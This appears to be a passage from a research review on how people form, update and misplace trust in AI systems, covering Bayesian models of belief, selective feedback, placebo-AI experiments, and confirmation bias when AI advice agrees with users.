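which here is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. If she applies the Beta–Bernoulli rule to her tally, her estimate gets closer to 0.94 with every batch of answers. Her arithmetic is correct, and she has not twisted any evidence. Her mistake is to assume that an answer is right whenever she hasn't noticed anything wrong with it. If she knew that she catches only three errors in ten, she could divide 6 by 0.3 and recover the true figure of 20. But to learn that, she would need someone to check the answers that she had accepted.

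A user also stops receiving evidence when she stops using the system. Suppose a new user with p = 0.6 and S = 5 will quit using a tool if her estimate of its accuracy falls below 0.5. The tool is right 80 per cent of the time, and she notices every error. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate falls to 3/6 and she continues. If the second is also wrong, her estimate falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, and she quits without learning that the tool is good. This happens to 4 per cent of such users. Others quit later, because the estimate falls below 0.5 whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones by two. By the standard formula for random walks, the total chance of quitting is (0.2/0.8)², or about 6 per cent.

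If the tool were right only 40 per cent of the time, every user would eventually stop using it. Users who overrate a tool keep using it and discover their mistake, but users who underrate it stop and get no more evidence that could correct them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

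This can happen even when people don't give up an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner tries an option twice. The option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The average of all observed payoffs is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative 59 per cent of the time, because ten new payoffs dilute a good first impression but only one dilutes a bad one. A firm that moves most of its work away from an assistant after a poor first week, but keeps it for a few small jobs, is in a similar position.

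It is less clear that the user who left after two failures made an error. If tools vary in accuracy in the way her default belief assumes, those that fail twice at the start are right 43 per cent of the time on average, which is what she concluded. Her tool was one of the good ones and happened to fail early. Denrell proves more generally that the beliefs of learners who follow Bayes' rule are correct on average even when they sample less of what disappoints them, but that under standard assumptions more than half of them end up below the average. A smaller number end up far enough above it to make up the difference. The user may still have been too hasty, since another try takes little effort and a good tool could serve her for years.

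With a firmer default belief (p = 0.6 and S = 20), she would leave only when wrong answers outnumbered right ones by five, and her chance of ever abandoning the good tool would fall from about 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But she would take 25 answers on average to leave the tool that is right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 for the user with S = 5. Denrell and March describe this trade-off, in which slower learning makes people less likely to reject good options too early but also makes them persist longer with bad ones.

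The hot stove effect corrects misplaced trust only if users notice failures. The tool that is right 40 per cent of the time appears right 82 per cent of the time to a user who notices 30 per cent of its errors, and by the same formula about 95 per cent of such users would never stop using it. Since errors in AI output are often hard to spot, the effect may correct trust in AI much less than it corrects trust in things whose failures are obvious.

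Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe an equilibrium in which each player acts in the best way given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. However often they play, the players see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. For example, a hospital director might ban an AI tool because she expects doctors to follow it blindly, and under the ban she will never find out whether they would have. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such untested beliefs "superstitions" and apply the idea to economic policymakers.

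The director's belief matters most if she would act differently without it. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) claimed that under certain conditions a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone is right about what the others would do. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) disproved this with a counterexample, so it is harder than they thought to say when the false beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium don't affect the outcome.

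Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested how selective feedback affects trust between people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy, even when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates. One group found out whether a stranger was trustworthy only if they trusted that stranger, another found out every time, and a third never found out. The group that found out every time became less cynical than the other two. Selective feedback can therefore sustain cynicism, but the participants may have become cynical in some other way. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions the theory that people underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes, on the principle of "better safe than sorry".

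Giving up on something can also mean losing what one had learned about it. In the model in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007), a decision-maker who keeps accepting opportunities gets increasingly precise information for judging the next one, but a single rejection returns her to the information she started with. This fits AI assistants fairly well, because a firm that drops one for a year will come back to a different model, and its old records will be little help in judging it.

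### Which beliefs more data corrects

More data eventually corrects a strong default belief, provided that the person was not completely certain. The amount needed is proportional to S. The user with S = 10 reached 0.63 after 100 answers, whereas the user with S = 100 would reach it after seeing 1,000 answers, 600 of them right. An AI system's developer may replace the model before anyone has collected 1,000 answers.

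When someone doubts a test, the effect of further tests depends on whether they could share its flaws. The person in the earlier example has a 0.8 belief in the system and a 70 per cent belief in the test. If the system fails three different tests, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being valid, her belief falls from 0.8 to 0.51, then 0.21, then 0.07. If it instead fails the same test three times, and the possible flaw is a wrong answer key that would produce the same result every time, her belief goes to 0.51, 0.50 and 0.54, and further failures raise it back towards 0.8. An untrustworthy system would pass a valid test one time in five, so a long unbroken run of failures suggests that the test is broken. Repeating a test that people distrust may therefore achieve nothing, even if they reason perfectly.

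If someone misreads evidence more often than Rabin and Schrag's threshold, a false belief tends to get stronger with each new signal. More accurate signals raise the threshold. At q = 0.25, a person whose signals are right 60 per cent of the time may become certain of a falsehood, but at 75 per cent the threshold is 1/3 and she always reaches the truth. Rabin and Schrag also expect people to misread objective results, such as multiple-choice answers, less often than ambiguous ones, which would lower q.

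More experience of the same kind only makes the bookkeeper who notices 30 per cent of errors surer that the tool is 94 per cent accurate. She would learn more by thoroughly checking 50 randomly chosen answers, which would turn up about ten errors. The user who left after two failures needs results from answers she did not request herself, such as a colleague's record with the same tool.

These models show what can happen under certain assumptions, but they cannot establish how often it does. The threshold of 1/6 follows from simple algebra, which does not indicate how often real users misread a bad answer. Gershman says it is still unknown whether people actually reason about auxiliary hypotheses as his analysis describes. Some evidence on how common misreading is in another field comes from an experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues. Almost two thirds of participants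 made choices consistent with a limited-memory model, in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

Researchers also cannot identify the mechanism only from how far someone's belief moved. Imagine four users who all expected an assistant to be right 90 per cent of the time, see test results in which it got 60 of 100 questions right, and now say 75 per cent. One had a firm prior (S = 100) and updated correctly. The other three had weaker priors (S = 10). One of them moved only about half as far as she should have, one now thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the test was irrelevant, and one misread a third of the wrong answers as right. To tell the four apart, a researcher would have to measure how firmly each held her view beforehand, ask what she thought of the test before she saw the score, and check how many wrong answers she believes she saw.

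## Experiments on first beliefs and on learning from feedback

Researchers can measure what people expect of an AI system before they use it and how that expectation changes as the system gets things right or wrong. Most of these experiments use a simulated AI whose answers the researchers wrote in advance, so they know exactly how often it is right and can compare that with what each participant believes.

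### Expecting help from an AI that does not exist

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, analysed the results of 64 people who each did 400 trials of a dull perception task. In each trial, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and the participant pressed a key to show which of two similar letters, such as E or F, it was. For half of the trials, the screen showed an AI system as active and adapting the task to the participant's stress, measured by electrodes on the fingers. For the other half it showed the AI as off, though there was no AI in either half.

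Before the task, Kloft and colleagues told 31 participants that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the other 33 that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. Averaged over both groups, and over estimates from before and after the task, participants still put their score at 142 of 200 letters correct with the AI and 130 without it. The researchers detected no effect of the description on these estimates.

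A small study can easily miss an effect, though. Participants also rated whether they would do better with the AI, on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. The group averages can be calculated from the published regression estimates. Before the task, people given the good description averaged about 4.8 and people given the bad one about 4.6. When they looked back afterwards, the averages were about 4.7 and 3.9. The later gap could be chance in groups of this size, but the warning may have mattered more once people had some experience to interpret.

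An online replication shows the warning's effect more clearly. Kloft and colleagues recruited 95 people, analysed data from 90, and gave everyone the bad description. Of the 90, 46 had to answer every comprehension question correctly before continuing, while the other 44 took the same quiz but could continue whatever they answered. Those who didn't have to pass expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to pass expected only about three more, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. They still expected to be somewhat faster with the AI and to do somewhat better overall.

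So part of the apparent resistance was probably inattention. The rest seems to come from people's general beliefs about AI. When asked to explain their expectations, many participants described AI as a helper that would make the task easier, and one wrote of earlier AI models, "I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Someone who has used several helpful systems has evidence that such systems help, and may wonder why anyone would build an assistant that makes people worse at recognising letters. They may also doubt the researchers. In the laboratory study, only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

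Participants did do slightly better when they thought the AI was on, getting 90.1 per cent of letters right instead of 89.4 and responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611. The accuracy gain was between one and two letters out of 200, whereas they had expected about 13. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making to the response times and concluded that people took in information faster when they believed they had help. This is a small example of self-confirming trust. A firm that compared its employees' work with and without an assistant could credit the assistant with an improvement that came from the employees' own effort. It could avoid this mistake by giving some employees a dummy version, as medical researchers do with sugar pills.

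### Descriptions that did change expectations

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to conflict with this one. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word-unscrambling puzzles and various descriptions of an assistant that supposedly adjusted the difficulty. In fact, everyone's puzzles came from the same set and nothing was adjusted. The first experiment, which analyzed data from 255 people, had three groups. One believed that the difficulty depended on their errors, another believed that an AI was reading their stress through a webcam, and the third expected no help. Only the group with the supposed error-based assistant clearly expected to do better than the third group.

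In the second experiment, each of 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved 61 per cent, or about 24 out of 40, in both conditions. After they had tried the puzzles, their ratings of their own performance fell by about the same amount in both conditions. Doing the puzzles therefore didn't remove their belief that the AI had helped.

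The participants had little evidence to correct them, since a person who solves a puzzle can't tell whether a harder one would have appeared without the AI. Some also saw help that wasn't there. In the first experiment, people told the webcam story thought the puzzles had adapted to their stress, and people told the error story were more inclined to think the puzzles had adapted to their performance. Kosch and colleagues suggest that an easy puzzle after a mistake looked like confirmation, while other sequences went unnoticed. That would be the kind of misreading Rabin and Schrag's model describes.

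The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kosch and colleagues compared telling people they had an assistant with telling them they had none, and never told anyone that the assistant was harmful. Kloft and colleagues also found that people expected more when they thought an AI was on. They tested a negative description as well, which noticeably lowered expectations only when people had to prove they had understood it.

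### Differences between people

Default beliefs also vary from person to person. In the experiment that produced the half-rate figure in the discussion of formal models, Biswas and colleagues asked 240 people how much they trusted automation in general, and later how accurate they thought a particular AI would be on a task they had not yet seen it do. Each extra point on the five-point scale of general trust was associated with an accuracy estimate about 8 percentage points higher. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also started out more optimistic, so familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily make people wary of it.

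Initial expectations of AI can also be too low. Kosch and Kloft's tasks involved a helper, and people may expect less of AI in other roles. Kloft and colleagues mention a study by Ragot and colleagues in which people liked AI-generated art less when it was labelled as AI-made. They also cite surveys in which the British public's fears about AI outweighed its excitement. But someone who worries about AI's effect on society can still expect it to help her recognise letters.

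First experiences of a system matter too. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues on how users' experiences bias their picture of an AI system, and other studies in which first impressions affected how much people relied on one. Experiments can usefully vary the order of results because the Beta–Bernoulli benchmark ignores it. Under that benchmark, a user who sees three errors and then seven right answers should end with the same estimate as one who sees the seven right answers first. If their estimates differ, at least one user has departed from the benchmark. Whether that is a mistake depends on the system, since an assistant may improve or deteriorate with each update, in which case its latest answers deserve more weight than earlier ones.

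### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues then measured how those starting beliefs changed. Their participants, all adults in the United States, did ten rounds of each of three tasks with what they believed was a single AI. The researchers set its accuracy at 30 per cent for spotting grammatical errors, 60 per cent for planning a day trip, and 90 per cent for answering questions about pictures. They varied the order of the tasks, and so the order in which participants saw good and bad performance.

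In each round, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, so even those who had not used the AI could track its accuracy. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. The experiment produced 7,200 rounds of data.

For each round, Biswas and colleagues calculated how far the participant's belief should have moved:

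change = (outcome − current Bayesian estimate) / (S + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and S is the firmness of the starting belief. Someone who starts at 70 per cent with an S of 10 and sees a wrong answer should drop by 0.70/11, or 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then compared the actual changes with the calculated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people changed their beliefs as much as they should under Bayes' rule, and a slope of 0 that their changes were unrelated to it. The slope was 0.52 when the researchers included only participants whose S they could estimate cleanly, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules.

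Suppose the person who started at 70 per cent does ten rounds of the grammar task, in which the AI gets three answers right and seven wrong. By Bayes' rule she should end at (7 + 3)/20, or 50 per cent. If she updates at half speed, she ends at 60 per cent and still thinks the AI is right more often than not, although it got most of the answers wrong.

Such beliefs also affected whether participants let the AI answer a question. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of doing so by a little under a fifth. Among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to hand over the question.

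### Reports that did not move

An average speed of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should each time, or that people often don't move at all. In August 2026, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 per cent of the stated beliefs did not change by even one point after feedback. The overall slope in the reanalysis was 0.494, but among the reports that changed it was 0.949, close to what Bayes' rule prescribes.

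Biswas and colleagues measured what people entered on a scale, and people can leave the number unchanged even when their belief has shifted. The researchers don't conclude that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention, or that they learn nothing when they don't. Someone who thinks an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, with an S of 10, should move only to 90.9 per cent after another right answer. She may feel slightly more confident but see no reason to move the slider. Other participants may think in round numbers, or be tired of a question they have already answered twenty times. Consistent with this, reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the participant had predicted.

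The figure of 0.949 also comes only from reports in which people changed their estimates. Suppose someone should lower her estimate by 4 points after each of four errors, and she ignores three and lowers it by 8 points after the other. She has moved half as far as she should in total, but her one change was twice the prescribed size. A slope near 1 among such changes is therefore compatible with quite poor learning.

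Rounding doesn't seem to explain the whole result, however. If a person's belief falls by one point a round and she reports in steps of five, she will leave her answer unchanged in four rounds out of five and lower it by five points in the other, so on average her reports keep up with her belief. The halved average speed must come from some other lag, whether in what people believe or in what they bother to report.

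The participants who never changed an answer in all 30 rounds support this. The outcomes they saw contradicted their predictions about as strongly as the outcomes other participants saw. At the start of a task, their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average, much like everyone else's. By the end, they were still off by about 30 points, while the others had reduced their error to about 21. The data can't show whether they learned from the outcomes without changing their answers.

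Biswas and colleagues also tried to find out how each person learned by fitting 18 models to each ten-round series of reports. A model with no change fitted best in 36 per cent of the series they could classify. The next most common best fit was a model in which people react differently to good and bad news. But when the researchers tested their method on artificial series generated from known models, it correctly identified the no-change model only 60 per cent of the time and some others as little as 4 per cent of the time, so ten reports are too few to establish how an individual learns.

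### A few confident errors

Other researchers report that people react strongly to errors. The best-known example is "algorithm aversion", a term that goes back to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). Biswas and colleagues summarise that work as showing that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would suggest, so people avoid an algorithm even when it is better than the alternative.

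*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) uses a betting game to show how long such a loss can last. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth. Normally the AI was right 70 per cent of the time and showed more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For some participants, though, the AI got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with a stated confidence of 70 per cent or more each time. It then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions.

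People who had seen these five errors bet about 5 cents on average, against 7 in the group that saw none. They also won less, about 4.0 cents per question after the errors compared with 5.2. A run of five right answers with very low stated confidence did less damage to bets. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
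|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error did not reduce bets by enough to rule out chance, which is some evidence against the idea that one mistake ruins an AI's reputation. Three or more errors did reduce bets, but nine reduced them no more than five did. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow in one place and as absent in another. By the last 20 questions, the five-error group's judgements of whether the AI was right had almost recovered, but people were still reluctant to bet money on it.

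This reluctance was less clearly a mistake. In its normal phases, the AI never showed more than 55 per cent confidence in a wrong answer, so its high-confidence answers were always right. By question 15, a typical participant in the five-error group had seen two or three right answers and five wrong ones at 70 per cent confidence or above. By question 60, she would have seen about 14 right and five wrong, or 74 per cent right, while a participant in the group without errors would have seen about 16, all right. If she gave every question equal weight, she should therefore have trusted high confidence less than the error-free group through to the end. She also had no way of knowing whether the errors would return.

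The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because participants bet on their own judgement of its answer. Someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that.

### Beliefs that spread to other tasks

In both experiments, people judged an AI on one task partly by what it had done on another. Biswas and colleagues found that a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. A user impressed by an assistant's grammar might therefore expect slightly too much of its travel plans. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave some participants a mixture of trivia and mathematics questions, and the AI made confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other, so more than half of the drop carried over.

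In the first experiment, experience with one task affected people's expectations about the next. The researchers assigned the order of the tasks at random, and the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task predicted people's next starting belief when the analysis left out their stated beliefs. Temperament cannot explain that result, but it could still account for part of the correlation, because an optimist will give high numbers at the end of one task and at the start of the next.

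Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. This standard seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and did not know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. A system that gets seven out of ten grammar questions wrong might well have been built carelessly, so it's reasonable to expect a little less of its travel plans. The experiment can't show whether a carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10 is too much, because the right amount depends on how strongly an AI system's abilities are correlated in practice.

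Letting a judgement about one system spread to an unrelated one is harder to defend. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had used a poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. A supplier with a good product may therefore have to overcome distrust caused by a competitor's poor one.

### Worse advice and more trust

The participants in these two experiments learned the correct answer every time. Advice is harder to judge by inspection alone. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four image-classification experiments with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Some participants sorted abstract figures according to rules they did not know, and others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or fake. They did their task once alone and once with advice from a simulated AI, which became much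 less accurate partway through and then improved again.

In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, trust in the AI rose and distrust fell after its advice got worse. The researchers had expected people to notice the bad advice and trust the AI less. People may have been unable to tell good advice from bad, since someone who can't spot a fake face can't tell when the AI has misjudged one. They had also used the system for longer by then, and familiarity alone might have made them more comfortable with it. Under either explanation, people can come to trust an AI more without good evidence that it is reliable.

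The researchers also told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice critically. These participants did worse than those given neutral instructions, and their ratings of trust and distrust were no different.

Scepticism can do harm, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time about whether a picture is real or fake. Someone who always follows it will also be right 80 per cent of the time. If she rejects one piece of advice in five at random, she will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases. With only two possible answers, rejecting advice improves her results only if more than half of what she rejects is wrong. A general warning to be careful doesn't give her the skill to pick out the wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau discuss this problem in connection with chatbot disclaimers, which are usually just as general.

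### Why people seem to react both too little and too much

These results seem to conflict, because people updated too slowly in one experiment and lost trust quickly and lastingly in another. Part of the conflict disappears because a large reaction can still be smaller than Bayes' rule requires. Someone who has barely thought about an AI might suppose that it is right 90 per cent of the time, with an S of only 2. Under Bayes' rule, one error should lower her estimate to 1.8/3, or 60 per cent. If she updates only half as much as she should, her estimate falls to 75 per cent. An observer would see a 15-point drop after a single mistake, even though she has reacted too little.

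The pattern of errors also differed. Biswas and colleagues scattered errors at random through each task, as one would expect from a system of fixed quality, whereas in the betting game the errors came in a row and with high stated confidence. An AI that is right 70 per cent of the time will get five particular questions in a row wrong only about once in 400 tries. A participant who sees this has good reason to suspect that the system has changed, or that its confidence scores no longer mean what they did. Under the Beta–Bernoulli benchmark, which assumes constant accuracy, this suspicion would count as an overreaction.

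The researchers also measured different things. Someone who thinks she is right 70 per cent of the time might go from always relying on an AI to never using it after lowering her estimate of its accuracy from 71 to 69 per cent. Studies of which adviser people choose can therefore find a large reaction where a study of their beliefs would find very little.

People may still overreact to AI errors to some extent. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which people who had first read favourable ratings of a poor video game judged it even more harshly. Similar disappointment could make an AI system with a very good reputation lose more trust than its errors deserve. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, AI errors were also slightly more likely than successes to change people's reports, even after accounting for how surprising each outcome was. Biswas and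 colleagues warn, however, that coarse reporting could produce the same pattern.

On balance, the evidence for slow updating is better, because Biswas and colleagues measured starting beliefs and compared the changes with an explicit standard. But that evidence applies to ordinary, scattered errors. None of these experiments exposed the same people to both scattered errors and sudden runs of confident errors while measuring how firmly they held their beliefs. An experiment would need to do this to find out when people switch from one kind of reaction to the other.

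### From short tasks to ordinary use

The sessions were short, and the participants had little to lose. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average. Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3, and a wrong answer in any of these experiments cost at most a little money. People who could lose a client or harm a patient might study an AI's errors more closely, but they might also be more tired and hurried than someone who has set aside time for an experiment.

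The people in the final analyses were also unusually careful readers. Kosch and colleagues excluded about one participant in five for misunderstanding the description of the system, and Biswas and colleagues removed 18 people who failed comprehension checks. These exclusions make sense in a study of how people use information, but outside the laboratory nobody screens out people who misread a test report. In the replication by Kloft and colleagues, expectations stayed far higher among people who did not have to show that they had understood, which suggests that such exclusions matter a great deal.

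Expectations of AI may also have changed since Kosch and colleagues published their study in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Someone who now uses one every day has much more experience to draw on, so her default belief is probably firmer, and possibly more accurate, than those of the study's participants.

Ten rounds are also too few to show where slow learning ends. A slope of one half cannot hold forever, because a person who always moved half as far as she should would never reach the truth, however much evidence she saw. People might catch up after a few hundred answers, or they might settle on a wrong figure and stop thinking about it.

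The most important difference between these experiments and ordinary use may be the feedback. Both Biswas and colleagues and Dhuliawala and colleagues always showed participants the correct answer within moments, and participants in the Biswas experiment still updated their beliefs at only about half the prescribed speed. Ordinary users get selective feedback, so they may learn even more slowly.

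## Experiments on agreement as a reason for trust

People who don't have the correct answers may judge a system's answers by their own opinions. Someone who is sure of an answer counts the system as right when it agrees with her and wrong when it doesn't. She can come to trust a system because it makes the same mistakes she does.

Suppose the bookkeeper answers 20 yes-or-no tax questions, feels sure of every answer, and gets 14 right. She puts the same questions to three assistants, and each of them also gets 14 right:

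| Assistant | Right where she is right (14 questions) | Right where she is wrong (6 questions) | Accuracy | Agreement with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| B | 11 | 3 | 70% | 70% |
| C | 8 | 6 | 70% | 40% |

If she marks the assistants by her own answers, A gets a perfect score and C fails. Yet A can never correct her, whereas C is right about all six questions that she got wrong. For yes-or-no questions in general,

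agreement − accuracy = (her error rate) × (2y − 1)

where y is the share of her errors that the system repeats. Agreement therefore overstates a system's accuracy whenever the system repeats more than half of her errors.

### Reliance without performance feedback

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 participants to predict whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. They used 20 cases from a pilot study in which people felt confident and at least 80 per cent gave the same answer. This majority answer was right in 14 cases. Lu and Yin scripted three models that were also each right in 14 cases but agreed with the majority answer in 8, 14 or all 20. Each participant worked with one model, made a prediction before and after seeing its answer, and never learned which answers were right.

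Everyone then did ten cases that people in the pilot had felt unsure about. All three models gave identical advice on these cases, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier agreement. Compared with people who had used the least agreeable model, those who had used the most agreeable one gave final answers that matched the model's more often (by 0.34 standard deviations) and switched to its answer more often after first disagreeing (by 0.49 standard deviations). Their reliance was higher both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. People also thought the more agreeable model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

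In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases before the last ten began. They set the model's accuracy and its agreement with the usual answer each at 50 or 80 per cent. People relied more on the more accurate model, by 0.39 standard deviations on the first measure and 0.32 on the second. Earlier agreement no longer had a clear overall effect on reliance, although people who had used the more accurate model still rated it more competent if it had agreed with them.

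People followed the accurate model slightly less when it had agreed with them more, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people begin to doubt themselves when they learn that a model was accurate despite often contradicting them. Such doubt would be reasonable, because on yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees only half the time with a model that is right 80 per cent of the time can be right at most 70 per cent of the time.

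A third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with it when they felt sure reduced their reliance on it by a little under 0.3 standard deviations, but only if they had also felt sure when they agreed. The groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it in at most eight of 12 cases. This makes the result less secure than the others, because selecting people by their behaviour during an experiment can reintroduce differences that random assignment had removed.

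### When agreement is good evidence

Judging a system by agreement is often sensible. Lu and Yin cite research on human advisers in which agreement was a reliable guide to an adviser's quality when the two people judged independently, and a misleading one when they shared biases. If a user is right with probability h, a system is right with probability s, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent, then

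agreement = hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)

A bookkeeper who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with a perfect assistant on 90 per cent of questions, and will agree on 58 per cent of them with an assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time. She could notice that gap within fifty questions. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, she will agree with the two assistants on 60 and 52 per cent of questions, and would need hundreds of questions to tell them apart. If she is guessing, she will agree with any assistant about half the time.

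Agreement can also support a particular answer. When two independent sources are each right 70 per cent of the time, a yes-or-no answer they agree on is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. Assistant A is also right 70 per cent of the time, but it repeats all the bookkeeper's errors, so the answers they agree on are still right 70 per cent of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two people who independently miscalculate a tax bill will rarely get the same wrong sum.

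So the inference works when the user has good judgement, her errors are independent of the system's, and the questions she can judge resemble the ones she needs help with. Lu and Yin's participants met none of these conditions. They felt sure of answers that were often wrong, the model that agreed with them most repeated those errors, and they then relied on it when they were unsure. People also don't always notice when sources aren't independent. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yaniv and colleagues in which people were confident in a consensus of redundant opinions.

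### Advice to professionals

Professionals usually judge cases in their own field better than lay people do, so they have more reason to trust an AI system that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and a mock AI system's assessments. Participants trusted and accepted its recommendations more when they matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found a similar preference among police officers, and good explanations did not persuade the officers to abandon their intuitive judgement.

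Professionals who behave this way may catch some of an AI system's errors, but they will have trouble using the system to correct their own. Guidance from Health Education England warns clinicians against both accepting AI output uncritically because it matches their intuition and rejecting it without due consideration because it doesn't.

The findings are weaker evidence of bias than they look. People can accept advice that matches their own view without changing their minds, so a higher acceptance rate for such advice is almost inevitable. The trust ratings are more informative, but they may also be reasonable, since a psychologist who is usually right should trust a system less when it contradicts her. Whether the self-described experts were right to be more sceptical depends on whether they were more accurate, and people can be wrong about their own expertise.

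The most harmful cases occur when the professional and the system make the same mistake. Rosenbacke (2025) calls this false confirmation and distinguishes it from cases in which a clinician abandons a correct diagnosis because of the system's wrong advice, or ignores correct advice and keeps a wrong diagnosis. In a study by Rosenbacke, physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections, and false confirmation accounted for two thirds of all errors.

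In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for false confirmation among 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with a real AI model's prediction in view. In each round, they assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

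Rosbach and colleagues first analysed cases in which the expert's original estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For every extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's original one, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. This alone does not show confirmation bias, because an expert who always moved 39 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same figure.

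Rosbach and colleagues compared the weight that experts gave to close and distant advice when their original estimate had been wrong. When the AI's prediction was within 15 points of that estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, and the expert's original view had a weight of 0.25. When the prediction was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. A fixed habit of ignoring advice or deferring to it would not produce this difference, so the researchers attribute it to confirmation bias. Average confidence was also higher with close advice (3.87 on a five-point scale) than with distant advice (3.24).

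There are other possible explanations. The model's predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and often badly wrong for the rest. A prediction far from an experienced pathologist's own is therefore more likely to be one of the bad ones, and she should give it less weight. The weights are also hard to estimate when the two predictions are close together, because the predictions then rise and fall together from image to image. On a simpler measure, the experts moved about 55 per cent of the way towards close advice and 49 per cent towards distant advice, which is a small difference. No one did a second round without the AI, so the study can't show how much the experts' estimates would have changed anyway.

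Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but the figure of 0.61 breaks down into 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that automation bias took over, with hurried experts following the AI whether or not it agreed with them. The rise in reliance supports an increase in automation bias, but the lower figure may not mean that confirmation bias weakened. The figure also falls when experts move further towards all advice, even if their preference for advice that agrees with them is unchanged. The comparison of weights could have separated the two effects, but it combined hurried and unhurried estimates.

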